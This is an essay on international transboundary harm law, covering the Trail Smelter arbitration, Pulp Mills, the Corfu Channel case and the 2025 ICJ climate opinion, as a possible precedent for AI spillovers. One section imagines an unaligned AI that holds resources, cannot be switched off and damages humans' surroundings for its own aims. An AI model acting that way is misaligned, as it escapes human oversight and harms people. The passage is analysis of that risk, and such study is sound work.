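# Transboundary harm law as a precedent for limiting AI spillovers

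## Spillovers between sovereigns, and why AI raises the question

Under international environmental law, a state must not let activities on its territory cause serious damage in another state. The rule grew out of pollution, such as when smoke from a metal smelter a few kilometres inside one country blows across the border and kills crops in the next. If the smelter and the farms were in the same country, the farmers could sue, a court could order the owner to pay or to cut the smoke, and the police could enforce the order. But when the smelter is across the border, the farmers' government cannot inspect it or close it. The government that can close it collects the taxes and bears none of the crop losses, and no higher government has authority over both. In the Trail Smelter award, a tribunal ruled on a dispute between the United States and Canada with nearly the same facts.

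The smoke is a spillover, meaning an effect of one holder's activity on people or property under another's control, which the first holder does not bear. A "holder" here is anyone who controls territory or resources. A sovereign holder is one that no higher authority can compel, which today means a state. The historical record of whether sovereign holders have kept their spillovers within limits mostly concerns smoke, acid rain, nuclear accidents and the ozone layer. That record is now relevant to people who study artificial intelligence, because AI systems can do damage across borders and might one day hold resources of their own.

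### The same right on both sides of the border

The classic statement of what sovereignty involves comes from the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Island of Palmas Case (or Miangas)* (1928), a dispute over a small island lying between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. The Swiss jurist Max Huber, the sole arbitrator, wrote that sovereignty between states "signifies independence", which he defined as the right to carry out the functions of a state in a territory and to keep every other state from doing so. This right has "as corollary a duty" to protect the rights of other states within that territory, in particular their integrity and inviolability. Huber reasoned that sovereignty divides up the space in which people live and act so that people everywhere have a minimum of protection. A state that kept all others out and then did nothing itself would leave people in its territory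 without that protection.

The smelter's government can insist that what happens on its land is its own business, but so can the government of the farms, whose land now has sulphur on it. An appeal to sovereignty cannot settle the matter, since both states have it in full. Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1972, includes both claims. It says that states have "the sovereign right to exploit their own natural resources" and the responsibility to ensure that activities under their jurisdiction or control "do not cause damage to the environment of other States", but it provides no rule for weighing the right against the responsibility.

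The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) give a more exact version. The Commission is a body of lawyers that codifies and develops international law for the UN General Assembly. It defines transboundary harm as harm to persons, property or the environment in a place under the jurisdiction or control of a state other than the one where the activity takes place, whether or not the two states share a border. The duty to prevent such harm, also called the no-harm principle, applies only to harm that is "significant". Significant harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial, and it must be measurable by objective standards. States must tolerate harm below this threshold. The threshold can change over time, because a loss that nobody valued in one decade may count as significant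 in the next.

The duty covers risk as well as actual damage. It applies to activities that have a high probability of causing significant harm or a low probability of causing disastrous harm. Risk is judged by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so a government cannot use its own failure to investigate as an excuse.

Above the threshold, the state owes due diligence. It must do what is reasonable given the risk and its means, but it need not succeed in preventing harm. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, repeated this in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, saying that a state must use all means reasonably available to it. States have long disagreed about how much care is reasonable. In the nineteenth-century *Alabama* arbitration, as the International Law Commission recounts, the United Kingdom argued for the care that governments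 ordinarily take in their domestic affairs, while the United States wanted diligence in proportion to the size of the matter and the strength of the state. The tribunal leaned towards the American version. It criticised the British case for overlooking a neutral state's obligation to amend insufficient laws, and on that view a state cannot use the weakness of its own laws as an excuse.

The duty has two important limits. The Commission gave states at risk a right to take part in managing the risk, but no veto over the activity. It also confined its articles to harm caused through "physical consequences", to exclude damage from monetary or socio-economic policy. The articles clearly cover smoke but not a currency devaluation, and it is harder to say whether they cover harm that travels as software.

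### Careful states and unpaid victims

A treaty binds the states that join it, while customary international law consists of unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. The duty to prevent is custom, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in the climate opinion, so a state owes it even if it has signed no treaty. The Commission's articles are an expert text, neither a treaty nor custom in themselves. As of July 2015, the International Law Commission's web page on the subject, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, listed no treaty based on them. Their weight comes from how well they describe the custom. Patricia Birnie and Alan Boyle, two leading writers in the field, found ample authority for treating the articles as codifying existing law.

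Even if the smelter's government does everything right by licensing the plant, inspecting it and requiring filters, a filter can still fail and the crops can die. The government has then breached no obligation. Lawyers therefore distinguish state responsibility from strict liability. State responsibility covers the consequences of a state breaking international law, including its duty to stop the breach and repair the harm. Strict liability, or liability without fault, is a duty to pay for damage whether or not anyone was careless.

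The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) address the second question. They start from the observation that accidents can happen even when a state has fully complied with its duty to prevent them. The Commission found that existing schemes mainly hold the operator liable (the company that runs the smelter, tanker or reactor), do not require the victim to prove fault, and may set limits and exceptions to compensation. States had accepted such liability for themselves essentially only for activities in outer space. The principles are non-binding. In the climate proceedings, some participants asked the International Court of Justice to address the consequences of lawful acts that do great damage. The Court declined, saying that the General Assembly's question concerned breaches. Victims therefore generally need a treaty or a national law to get compensation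 when the neighbouring state has met its duty of prevention.

### A court that needs permission, and no police

The International Court of Justice explains in its guide for the public that only states can be parties to disputes before it, and that it can hear a case only if the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction. This applies even when a state has clearly breached the law. States can consent in three ways: by an agreement to submit one particular dispute, by a clause in a treaty, or by a standing declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction towards any other state that has done the same. The Palmas arbitration, before a different tribunal, also rested on a special agreement, which the two governments signed in January 1925 after first writing to each other about the island in March 1906.

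Standing declarations that accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice come closest to a general duty to answer in court. As of July 2024, 74 of the 193 UN members had one in force, according to the United Nations' *Declarations recognizing as compulsory the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*. The United Kingdom was the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. The declarations of the United States and France had ended, and China and Russia were not on the list. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China.

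Many of the declarations have exceptions, some of which directly concern spillovers. Barbados excludes disputes over the prevention or control of marine pollution off its coast. Bulgaria narrowed its acceptance in 2015 to exclude disputes under the law of the sea, including those about protecting the marine environment.

Parties must comply with the Court's judgment. If the losing state does not, Article 94 of the United Nations Charter allows the winning state to go to the Security Council, which "may, if it deems necessary", recommend or decide on measures. According to *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2026), the Council has never done so and most likely never will. In the best-known example, the Court found in 1986 that the United States had broken customary law in its conduct towards Nicaragua and owed reparation. The United States ignored the judgment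 and then vetoed two Security Council resolutions on the subject (The Intercept, 2024).

The evidence suggests that the law still counts for something. Garay and colleagues also write that compliance with the Court's judgments "remains strong", though under growing pressure. States that lose mostly obey even though no police enforce the order, and it matters a great deal why. One reason may be selection, since a government that lets a court hear a case is often one that could live with losing it. Other possible reasons are reputation, the hope of winning the next case, and fear of retaliation by the neighbour.

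### Why AI raises the question

Part of the interest comes from an argument by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano about unaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their makers and users did not intend and would not endorse. If such systems controlled 1% of the world's resources, and humans controlled the other 99% with the help of AI systems that do serve them, the human share could be divided into 99 blocks, each the same size as the unaligned AI's share. If each block can use whatever strategy the unaligned AI uses to gain influence over the long-run future, each of the hundred holders should expect about a hundredth of that influence, and humans should end up with about 99% of it. Humans might do better still by acting together, for instance to shut down the unaligned systems.

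The premise that humans can copy in this way is called the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use, a human group of similar size has an analogous one that captures a similar amount of *flexible* influence, meaning influence that is useful for many different goals. Flexibility matters because people do not yet know what they will want in the long run, whereas the AI may already have precise goals. The assumption could well be false. It depends on solving alignment, since otherwise the unaligned systems would be better at thinking than anything on the human side. Christiano proposed it as a premise for other arguments and as something to work towards, not as a forecast. Critics also object that a small actor with enough destructive power does not have to compete fairly.

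Even if we grant the assumption and leave destructive power aside, the argument has a gap. Its conclusion is about shares of resources, and holding a share does not by itself protect anyone from what the other holder does with its share. Suppose humans hold 99 of 100 units of resources and the AI holds 1. The AI, acting purely for its own purposes, pollutes air and water that humans depend on, and humans lose a fifth of what they have. They are left with 79.2 units against the AI's 1. Their share has fallen from 99% to about 98.8%, so measured by share, almost nothing has changed. Copying the AI does not help much either. Humans could pollute the AI's surroundings in return, if it has any that it cares about, but this would not clean their own.

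In remarks that appear in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, Christiano suggests that AI probably makes humans richer in absolute terms, unless conflict leaves them worse off, and that the problem is their loss of influence relative to AI. The spillover worry is the reverse, that a party could keep nearly all of its relative position and still end up worse off in absolute terms, even without a war. Perhaps a party that holds 99% of everything could make the other one stop. A large state next to a small polluting one has the same kind of advantage, and we can check the record to see whether it has been enough.

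### Two cases to keep apart

In the first case, states answer for AI on their territory. Suppose a company in one country runs a system that damages hospitals or power grids in another. The system is the equivalent of the smelter, and the state where it runs has a duty to be careful. The two states share a legal order, meaning rules that both recognise as binding, with some accepted way to settle disputes and some consequence for breach. The law already covers private actors through the state. When the International Court of Justice wrote about the climate, it included the conduct of non-state actors within a state's "jurisdiction or effective control". Whether the old rule fits the new kind of harm, and whether states would follow it, are still open questions.

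In the second case, the holders share no legal order. The clearest example is an unaligned AI that controls resources and that no government can switch off. It cannot appear before the Court, has not consented to any legal obligations, and has no reason to treat customary law as binding.

The International Law Commission treats territory as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction, so a runaway AI system on servers in some country would remain that country's legal concern. But the country's duty to prevent harm requires only due diligence. Once its government has tried every reasonable means and failed, it can be in full compliance while the damage continues, and the affected states are then dealing with the system itself.

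In the first case, the rules and institutions developed for pollution might apply more or less as they stand. In the second, which involves an AI outside human control, they cannot, and only the motives that led states to restrain themselves might still be relevant. If those motives depend on courts, reputation and the prospect of future dealings among governments, the pollution record gives little reason to expect similar restraint from such an AI. If states restrained themselves out of plain self-interest, one can at least ask whether the AI would have the same interest.

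Some kinds of evidence are more useful here than others. A court ruling is good evidence of what the law is, but almost no evidence of whether anyone obeys it. The full history of a single arbitration is better because it includes what happened to the smoke afterwards, but it is one case between two governments that had agreed to arbitrate. What governments did after disasters is closer to a test of the rule, particularly where nobody could have forced them to pay. Liability treaties record what states were willing to promise, and the list of states that never joined is as informative as the text. Mathematical models can show which agreements would hold without an enforcer, given assumptions about what each party wants. Laboratory games put student volunteers in such situations for small sums of money, and governments may behave differently.

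In statistical studies of the acid rain treaties, it is difficult to separate the treaties' effects from what would have happened anyway, because the states that sign tend to be those that were already planning to cut emissions. Atmospheric measurements, unlike nearly all other evidence, do not rely on what governments report about themselves. A falling concentration of a banned gas means that somebody stopped emitting it, but does not show whether a treaty was the reason.

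## The case record: the Trail Smelter arbitration

Trail is a town on the Columbia River in British Columbia, about seven miles north of the border with Washington State. The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada smelted lead and zinc in a gorge there, and sulphur dioxide from its ores drifted down the valley onto American farms and forests. The United States and Canada took the dispute to a tribunal, which decided it in two stages, in 1938 and 1941. Both decisions appear in full in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941). The tribunal knew of no earlier international ruling on air pollution.

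### From private settlements to a tribunal

An American copper smelter at Northport, Washington, had already sent smoke into the valley. It ran on and off from about 1896 to 1921 and for some years released about 70 tons of sulphur a day. Its neighbours sued in the county courts, and it bought "smoke easements", or rights to send smoke over other people's land, first from sixteen landowners and later from thirty-four. Such disputes go roughly this way when both sides are subject to the same courts. The smelter at Trail may not have been able to buy easements in Washington, since there was an argument that state law barred a Canadian company from acquiring them. The tribunal took no position on that argument.

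In 1925 and 1927 the company at Trail built two 409-foot stacks and greatly increased its production. Its sulphur emissions rose from about 4,700 tons a month in 1924 to about 9,000 in 1926 and nearly 10,000 in 1930. A ton of sulphur makes about two tons of sulphur dioxide. J. H. Stroh, who farmed a few miles south of the border, made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that its smoke was doing damage, and paid farmers individually for about two years. In August 1928 local people formed a Citizens' Protective Association, whose members could not settle without the written consent of its board, after which the private settlements stopped.

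In August 1928 the two governments referred the matter to the International Joint Commission, a standing body they had created under a 1909 treaty on boundary waters. Its unanimous report of February 1931 put all damage up to 1 January 1932 at $350,000 and recommended that the company build plants to turn the sulphur into sulphuric acid. The report was only advisory, and the governments could not agree to adopt it because they disagreed over its definition of damage. Under that definition, the smelter would not have had to cut its fumes to prevent occasional damage from air pockets or unusual weather, although the company would still have had to pay for such damage. Canada wanted to adopt the report unchanged, but the United States rejected the narrower definition. In February 1933 the United States complained that the damage was continuing.

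The two governments signed a convention in April 1935. Canada agreed to pay the $350,000. A tribunal with one American, one Canadian and a Belgian chairman would decide whether the smelter had done damage since the start of 1932 and what Canada owed for it, whether the smelter had to stop causing damage, what controls it should adopt, and whether anyone should pay compensation because of those orders. The tribunal was to apply both international law and American law on such questions, and to seek a solution "just to all parties concerned".

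The United States claimed about $2.1 million, including interest, for more than 140,000 acres. In April 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000 for the period from January 1932 to October 1937, under 4% of the claim. The award included $16,000 for timber, and the rest was for farmland and other land. By mid-1936 the American government had already spent $89,655 on investigations, more than the whole award, and the tribunal refused to make Canada repay it. In March 1941 the tribunal found that the smelter had caused no damage between October 1937 and October 1940, and rejected a further claim for $34,807.

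### Proving that the smoke did the damage

Nobody disputed that the trees near the border were in poor condition. The American experts blamed mainly sulphur dioxide, while the Canadian experts blamed insects, disease, drought, bad logging and fire. The tribunal thought all of them were honest but suspected both sides of overstating their case. It quoted an American judge who, in an earlier smelter case, had found experts' descriptions of what they saw more useful than their opinions about the cause.

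The best evidence came from automatic recorders that each government had installed along the valley to measure sulphur dioxide in the air. In the growing season, the recorders often registered gas at almost the same moment in places many miles apart. Expert witnesses on both sides had assumed that surface winds carried the gas south, but then it should have reached the stations nearer the smelter first. The tribunal instead inferred that the gas rose into a higher air current, spread along the valley, and came down when the morning sun warmed the ground and mixed the layers of air. The recorders also showed that concentrations fell steeply until about six miles beyond the border and only gradually after that, which helped mark out the area of likely damage.

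The rest of the evidence was weaker. Scientists had exposed experimental plots to sulphur dioxide at Wenatchee in Washington and Summerland in British Columbia to find out what concentrations injured plants. The tribunal thought they had run too few trials for each kind of result, and there was some evidence of injury in the fields at concentrations that had done no harm in the plots. Experts had surveyed the crops, but not continuously, and the two countries' teams worked at different times and did not compare their findings. Neither government had counted the standing timber at the start of 1932, so the tribunal had to estimate the amount from surveys of 1927–28 and 1936–37.

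For crops, the tribunal compared yields inside and outside the affected area, using census figures together with the gas and weather records. It accepted that this could give only an estimate but, following a 1931 US Supreme Court decision, held that a wrongdoer should not escape payment because the loss is hard to measure. It was stricter about proof that a loss had occurred and that the smoke had caused it. It found no proof of damage to orchards or to property in Northport, and none that the fumes themselves had harmed livestock. It also refused to compensate local businesses for trade they had lost because their customers were poorer, calling this damage "too indirect, remote, and uncertain".

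The tribunal told the two governments that it did not yet know enough to set permanent controls, and they gave it until the end of 1940. During this trial period, the two scientists who had been advising the tribunal, one designated by each government, directed how the smelter ran, and Canada paid for the work. Their staff sent up balloons, sampled the gas from aeroplanes and tested several sets of limits, and they reported the results in 374 pages. When the United States claimed for new damage in these years, the tribunal examined every episode of gas that the Americans cited, and others that might have done harm, considering the length and strength of each, the season, the hour and the humidity. Its finding of no damage was, strictly, a finding that the United States had failed to prove any.

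Conditions for proof were fairly favorable. The smoke came from one large plant in a narrow valley, and the only other smelter nearby had closed in 1921. Even so, almost fifteen years passed between Stroh's complaint and the final decision.

### A rule from cases between American states

The tribunal could find no international decision on water pollution either. It turned to US Supreme Court decisions in lawsuits between American states, and reasoned that they were a fair guide as long as international law had no contrary rule and nothing in the US Constitution made them unsuitable.

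Missouri had sued Illinois over sewage in a river that flows into the Mississippi. The court refused to intervene because a case between states had to be "of serious magnitude, clearly and fully proved", and because Missouri was putting its own sewage into the Mississippi. New York lost its case against New Jersey over the pollution of New York Bay because equally reliable experts disagreed about whether a planned sewage scheme would foul the water. New Jersey won an order to stop New York City dumping waste at sea near New Jersey's bathing resorts.

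The closest case was Georgia's suit against two companies that ran copper smelters just across the border in Tennessee. The court wrote that a state has "the last word" on whether its mountains lose their forests and its people breathe pure air, and that it need not accept money instead. But one company settled by agreeing to pay annual compensation, and the court ordered the other to do only enough to "diminish materially the present probability of damage".

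From these cases the tribunal drew the award's most famous principle, that under international law a state may not use its territory, or let others use it, "in such a manner as to cause injury by fumes" in another state, or to people or property there. The rule applies only when the case is "of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. Both conditions help the polluter, and both derive from what the Supreme Court had required of Missouri and New York.

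The order that followed was stricter than the rule. As long as conditions in the valley stayed the same, the smelter could not cause any fume damage in Washington, and damage meant whatever one private person could recover from another in an American court. A farmer with a modest crop loss might well pass that test, though the loss would hardly seem serious between two nations. The tribunal did not explain why the thresholds differ. Perhaps the higher one determines whether a state has a case, and the lower one what the polluter must do once it has lost.

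### Hour-by-hour limits

The tribunal's final controls capped the sulphur that the smelter could release in any hour. The cap depended on the season, the time of day, whether the wind was likely to carry gas over the border, and how turbulent the air was, since turbulent air disperses smoke. The smelter measured turbulence with a wheel of small cups, and a half-hour score below 75 counted as bad, 75 to 149 as fair, 150 to 349 as good and anything higher as excellent. These are the caps for two parts of the day in the growing season, April to September, from the table in the United Nations text, in tons of sulphur an hour:

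| Turbulence and wind | 3 a.m. to three hours after sunrise | Three hours after sunrise to three hours before sunset |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, wind unfavourable | 0 | 2 |
| Bad, wind favourable | 2 | 6 |
| Fair, wind unfavourable | 4 | 6 |
| Fair, wind favourable | 4 | 9 |
| Good, wind unfavourable | 4 | 9 |
| Good, wind favourable | 6 | 11 |
| Excellent, any wind | 6 | 11 |

At six o'clock on a June morning, with a turbulence score of 100 and an unfavourable wind, the smelter may release 4 tons an hour. If a recorder at Columbia Gardens, about halfway to the border, then shows 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two 20-minute periods in a row, the smelter must cut its emissions by 4 tons an hour, in this case to zero, until the recorder has shown 0.2 or less for three such periods. At noon in the same weather, the cap would be 6 tons, and the same readings would lower it to 2. A separate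 rule requires a cut of 2 tons when it rains, but the smelter applies only the largest cut. The limits are tightest in the early morning because gas that has collected overnight comes down soon after sunrise.

In 1930 the smelter released 300 to 350 tons of sulphur a day, or about 13 to 15 an hour. By 1940 it released 127 a day, or a little over 5 an hour, which was well below the highest caps. The comparison with the caps is rough because the tribunal confirmed in May 1941 that they covered only untreated gas from the roasting plants. It still suggests that the final controls worked more by controlling when the smelter released gas than by reducing the total.

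Investigators from either government could inspect the smelter at all reasonable times, as well as any American land the fumes might have affected. The company had to keep its instrument records and send both governments a monthly account of its sulphur. From 1943 either government could ask for changes. If the other refused, each would appoint a scientist, and the two would decide. If the scientists disagreed, they would choose a third as chairman, and if they could not agree on one, the president of the American Chemical Society would choose. Their decision was final, so neither government could block a change the scientists thought necessary.

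The United States had proposed a fixed payment whenever the recorders showed more than a certain concentration for a certain time, so that it would not have to prove injury to particular crops after every episode. The tribunal refused, saying the scheme would "unduly and unnecessarily hamper" the smelter. It did provide for an indemnity if damage occurred again, even if the smelter had kept to every limit. That comes close to strict liability and goes further than the due diligence that states owe under the general duty. But the money would be due only if the two governments made arrangements for handling such claims, so payment depended on Canada's agreement.

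### Why the smoke fell

Canada complied with the tribunal. It paid the $350,000 and the $78,000, and during the trial period it let an international tribunal with an American member direct how a major Canadian plant was run, which is a considerable concession for a sovereign state. It is less clear whether the arbitration made the air cleaner.

Emissions fell from about 10,000 tons a month in 1930 to 3,400 in 1932, three years before the convention. The tribunal attributed this to the company's first sulphur-capturing plants and to the Depression. As business recovered, emissions climbed to 6,800 tons in 1935. They then fell to 3,250 in 1939 and rose to 3,875 in 1940. The tribunal found no proof that crops were damaged in 1937, the year before it issued its first order.

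So the orders cannot have caused most of the improvement. The prospect of them might have, since the company added more equipment in 1936 and 1937, when the convention was in force and the tribunal was about to sit or already sitting. The company might also have had a commercial reason to capture sulphur, if the resulting products sold well. In 1939 the smelter used 253 of the 360 tons of sulphur that its processes turned into gas each day, and its new units produced sulphuric acid, ammonium sulphate and pure sulphur. The tribunal listed "the general market situation" among the things that affected how much gas the company treated. The decisions contain no figures on costs or sales, and they end in 1941, so they don't show how much of the cost of capture the company recovered or whether the smelter kept to the final limits.

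My guess would be a mixture.

### How much of a precedent it is

Lawyers have cited the award ever since for the duty to prevent transboundary harm, but its authority on that point is open to doubt. A 1975 memorandum for a student moot court competition, published by the International Law Students Association, includes the objection that Canada had already accepted liability in the convention. If so, the tribunal did not need its famous sentence to decide the case, and courts give less weight to remarks that a decision does not depend on.

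The objection is a good one when applied to compensation. In 1938 the tribunal wrote that Canada had assumed international responsibility for the damage by treaty, and it declined to decide whether the smoke had violated American sovereignty. The objection is weaker when applied to the duty to stop causing damage. The convention left open whether the smelter had to avoid causing damage in future, so the tribunal needed a rule to decide that question. In 1941 it added that Canada had to keep the smelter's conduct in line with international law "apart from the undertakings in the Convention". Canada had not disputed the general principle.

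Another objection is that the tribunal took its rule from the domestic law of one party, the United States. A defender of the award can point out that Canada had agreed to this, writing in February 1934 that it "would be entirely satisfied" with the principles that American courts applied. Those principles also did not favour the American side, because they demanded so much of a state that sued.

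This reply does not address the fact that the Supreme Court can order American states to stop harming one another, while the United States and Canada had no such court above them. The tribunal thought that what was true between American states was "at least, equally true" between the two countries, but gave little explanation. Its other example, a dispute over a shooting range between two Swiss cantons, also came from inside a federation. Otherwise it relied on legal writers and on international decisions about other subjects. This is weak evidence of how sovereign states actually behaved in 1941. The award's standing today owes more to the later courts that adopted the duty.

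The two neighbours were also friendly. They had a joint commission before the dispute began, and the tribunal noted that each had an equal interest in fair compensation and in the rejection of unproven claims, because an American company might one day injure Canadians. Rival states could share this reason for restraint, since it requires little goodwill, but only if harm can plausibly run in both directions. Even these two countries have referred only one other major air pollution dispute to the commission, over the Detroit and St. Clair rivers.

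### The slag in the river

The smelter also put slag, the solid waste from smelting, into the Columbia River, which carried it into the United States. The American government raised this in the arbitration but produced no evidence of damage, and Canada argued that the convention covered only fumes. The tribunal left the point undecided. Later litigation concerns discharges into the river from 1930 to 1995, according to McCastlain, a lawyer who has written about it. The plant therefore went on discharging waste into the same valley through the river for more than half a century after the award, even though its smoke was subject to hourly limits.

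In *Pakootas v. Teck*, the Confederated Tribes of the Colville Reservation, in Washington, sued the smelter's present owner, Teck Metals, in an American federal court. They sued under CERCLA, a 1980 US statute that makes polluters pay for cleaning up hazardous waste and for damage to natural resources. Unlike the arbitration, the suit did not require Canada's consent or need the US government to take up the claimants' case, but it did require American courts to have jurisdiction over the company.

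The Tribes won cleanup-related costs and attorneys' fees in an earlier phase of the case, according to *Cultural Capital* (K&L Gates, 2025), and the Supreme Court of the United States declined to hear the company's appeal in *Teck Metals Ltd. v. Confederated Tribes of Colville Reservation* (2019). The present dispute is about natural resources. A trial judge ruled for Teck on these claims before trial, but in September 2025 a federal appeals court reversed that ruling and sent the claims back for trial in *Confederated Tribes v. Teck Cominco Metals Ltd* (Judge Gould, 2025). The court accepted that the Tribes could seek damages for lost uses of the river that are partly cultural.

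In 2026 the appeals court refused to reconsider its decision to revive the claims against the smelter's operator. Mealey's reported in *9th Circuit Won't Revisit Revival Of CERCLA Claims Against Smelter Operator* (2026) that the revived claims come to more than half a billion dollars. Canada paid $428,000 for the smoke damage, which is far less even after inflation, though the two sums cover different harms.

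Teck has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the statute "authorizes damages for the felt loss of a cultural connection to natural resources". The Tribes replied that lower courts do not disagree on the question and that the company had misdescribed the ruling, according to Mealey's *Tribes Defend CERCLA Damages Ruling In Opposing Smelter Operator’s High Court Bid* (2026). The Canadian province of British Columbia supports the company in its *Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026). The justices have since asked for the views of the solicitor general, who represents the US government before the court, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Tribal River Claims*.

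## What international courts have ruled on the duty to prevent harm

The Trail tribunal borrowed its rule from lawsuits between US states because it could find no international decision on pollution. Later courts could cite the tribunal and one another. In its climate opinion of 23 July 2025 (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025), the International Court of Justice traced the duty to prevent harm from the tribunal's 1941 award through a case about naval mines, an opinion on nuclear weapons and disputes over two Latin American rivers. It then applied the duty to the whole climate system. Courts developed much of this law in advisory opinions, in which judges answer a legal question in general terms and no country wins or loses.

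### From naval mines to the climate

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but in 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and Albania had warned no one. The Court wrote that no state may "allow knowingly its territory to be used" in ways that violate another state's rights. The case did not involve pollution, but it established that a state can be responsible for harm it knowingly tolerates as well as harm it causes. The Court also made proof easier for the victim. Albania's control of its waters did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines, but the Court accepted circumstantial evidence because Britain could not investigate inside Albania.

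Principle 21 of the 1972 Stockholm Declaration made this duty an environmental rule and extended it to areas that belong to no state, such as the high seas. Principle 2 of the 1992 Rio Declaration repeated it almost word for word. Neither declaration is legally binding. Read literally, both are stricter than the law courts later developed, because they make states responsible for ensuring that activities do no damage and do not mention reasonable care.

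The Court accepted the rule as law in 1996, in an advisory opinion on whether states may ever use nuclear weapons. It wrote that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states and of "areas beyond national control". The sentence had little effect at the time. The Court found that environmental law did not specifically prohibit nuclear weapons and only required states to take environmental factors into account. But judges have quoted the sentence ever since, and they relied on it heavily in 2025.

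The International Court of Justice introduced the standard of reasonable care in *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina's case against Uruguay over two mills on the river between them. The Court held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment, and that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment for industrial projects that may do such damage. In 2015, in two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, it extended this requirement to any activity that may do such damage. In May 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which interprets the main treaty on the oceans, advised a group of small island states that many of the treaty's provisions oblige states to act on climate change. The Court adopted much of the Tribunal's reasoning a year later.

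### What a court would ask

If a state complained about a chemical plant across the border, a court would first ask whose jurisdiction or control the plant is under, which usually depends on territory. It matters little whether a ministry or a private company runs the plant. A private company's conduct does not become the state's conduct, but the state is responsible for its own failure to regulate the company, as the International Court of Justice explained in its 2025 advisory opinion (United Nations text). Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, calls this duty to regulate private actors the opinion's "golden thread".

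The court would then ask what the government knew or should have known. Ignorance is a weaker defence now than it was for Albania, because due diligence requires states to seek out the scientific information they need to judge a risk. A state also may not wait for certainty. The Court agreed with the Law of the Sea Tribunal that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". A poor state that cannot obtain the science or act on it may still have an excuse.

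The duty to prevent harm applies only where there is a risk of significant harm, and what counts as significant depends on the surroundings. The same discharge might be trivial in a wide estuary and serious in a protected wetland. The duty also applies where some harm has already happened and more may follow.

To exercise enough care, a state needs laws, permits and a way to enforce them, and it must be vigilant in making the system work. The standard rises with the danger, the available technology and the state's means. In the commentary on its 2001 articles, the International Law Commission expects more from a state with a well-developed economy and government than from one less well placed. The Court quoted this with approval but added that limited means do not excuse undue delay or exempt a state altogether. The standard also changes over time, so a law that amounted to due diligence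 in 1995 could fall short thirty years later if the country has grown richer or scientists have learned more about the hazard.

Finally, the court would check whether the state assessed the risk and told its neighbour. Under the 2015 judgment, before starting an activity, a state must find out whether it risks significant harm across the border. If it does, the state must carry out an impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the other state and consult in good faith where this is necessary to work out preventive measures. The Commission's 2001 articles add that the planning state should put off its decision for up to six months while the other state replies. If the two states cannot agree, the planning state may still go ahead, but it must take the other state's interests into account.

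The Court leaves the content of an assessment largely to each state's own law. This weakens the procedure, because the government that wants the project also decides how thoroughly to assess it.

### Small chances of large harm

The Law of the Sea Tribunal said in 2024 that whether a risk is significant depends on the probability and severity of the harm taken together. The International Court of Justice followed, but neither gave a formula for combining them. The simplest reading is to multiply the two. Suppose a factory has a one-in-two chance each year of spoiling $10 million worth of a neighbour's crops, and a dam has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of collapsing and doing $50 billion of damage downstream. The expected loss is $5 million a year in both cases, so both need attention under the combined test. A court that considered only probability would address the factory but ignore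 the dam, which will probably not collapse while it is in use.

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles reach much the same result without multiplying probability by harm, since they too cover improbable disasters. They do not cover a small chance of modest harm. If the dam's collapse would cost only $50 million, the expected loss is $5,000 a year, and the neighbour probably has no case.

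A good reason to count improbable disasters is that prevention may be the only remedy that works for them. Paying afterwards is a tolerable substitute for preventing ordinary damage, but after a disaster the responsible state may be unable to pay, and the Court noted that environmental harm is often hard to reverse.

Nobody can directly observe a one-in-10,000 chance, so two honest governments could easily differ by a factor of a hundred in their estimates of the risk from the dam. The neighbour would have a strong case on one estimate and almost none on the other. The Court said that the existence of a significant risk "should be determined objectively". For the climate, it could use the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which it treats as the best available science. Most other hazards have no comparable body, so a dispute over them would probably look more like the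 one at Trail, where each government brought its own experts.

### Pulp Mills, question by question

Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on its bank of the River Uruguay, and one, the Orion mill, was running by the time the Court ruled. Under a 1975 treaty, the two countries had a joint river commission and each had to inform it of planned works that might do significant damage. The mills were clearly under Uruguay's jurisdiction, because they were on its land and had its permits. Uruguay also knew enough about the plans to inform the commission.

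In the Pulp Mills case (2010), the International Court of Justice ruled that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations by issuing initial environmental authorisations before informing the river commission it shared with Argentina. Argentina therefore could not comment while the plans could still be changed. The Court ruled for Uruguay on the substance, finding no conclusive evidence that it had failed to exercise due diligence or that the Orion mill's discharges had harmed the river. Argentina wanted the mill dismantled, but the Court decided that its finding of a procedural breach was sufficient redress, and the mill continued operating.

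In 2015, the Court similarly found that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess by building a road along the San Juan River without first studying the effects on Nicaragua, but that Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. Costa Rica had also complained about Nicaragua's dredging of the river. The Court found that the dredging posed no risk of significant harm, so Nicaragua had not needed to assess its effects.

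In Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), Jutta Brunnée, a law professor at Toronto, objects that in these judgments the Court seemed to think a state breaches the substantive duty only once harm has occurred, which is an odd way to read a duty of prevention. On that reading, a careless government whose mill happened to cause no harm would have breached only its procedural duties. Some of the judges had made similar criticisms, including Al-Khasawneh and Simma in their joint dissent in *Pulp Mills*.

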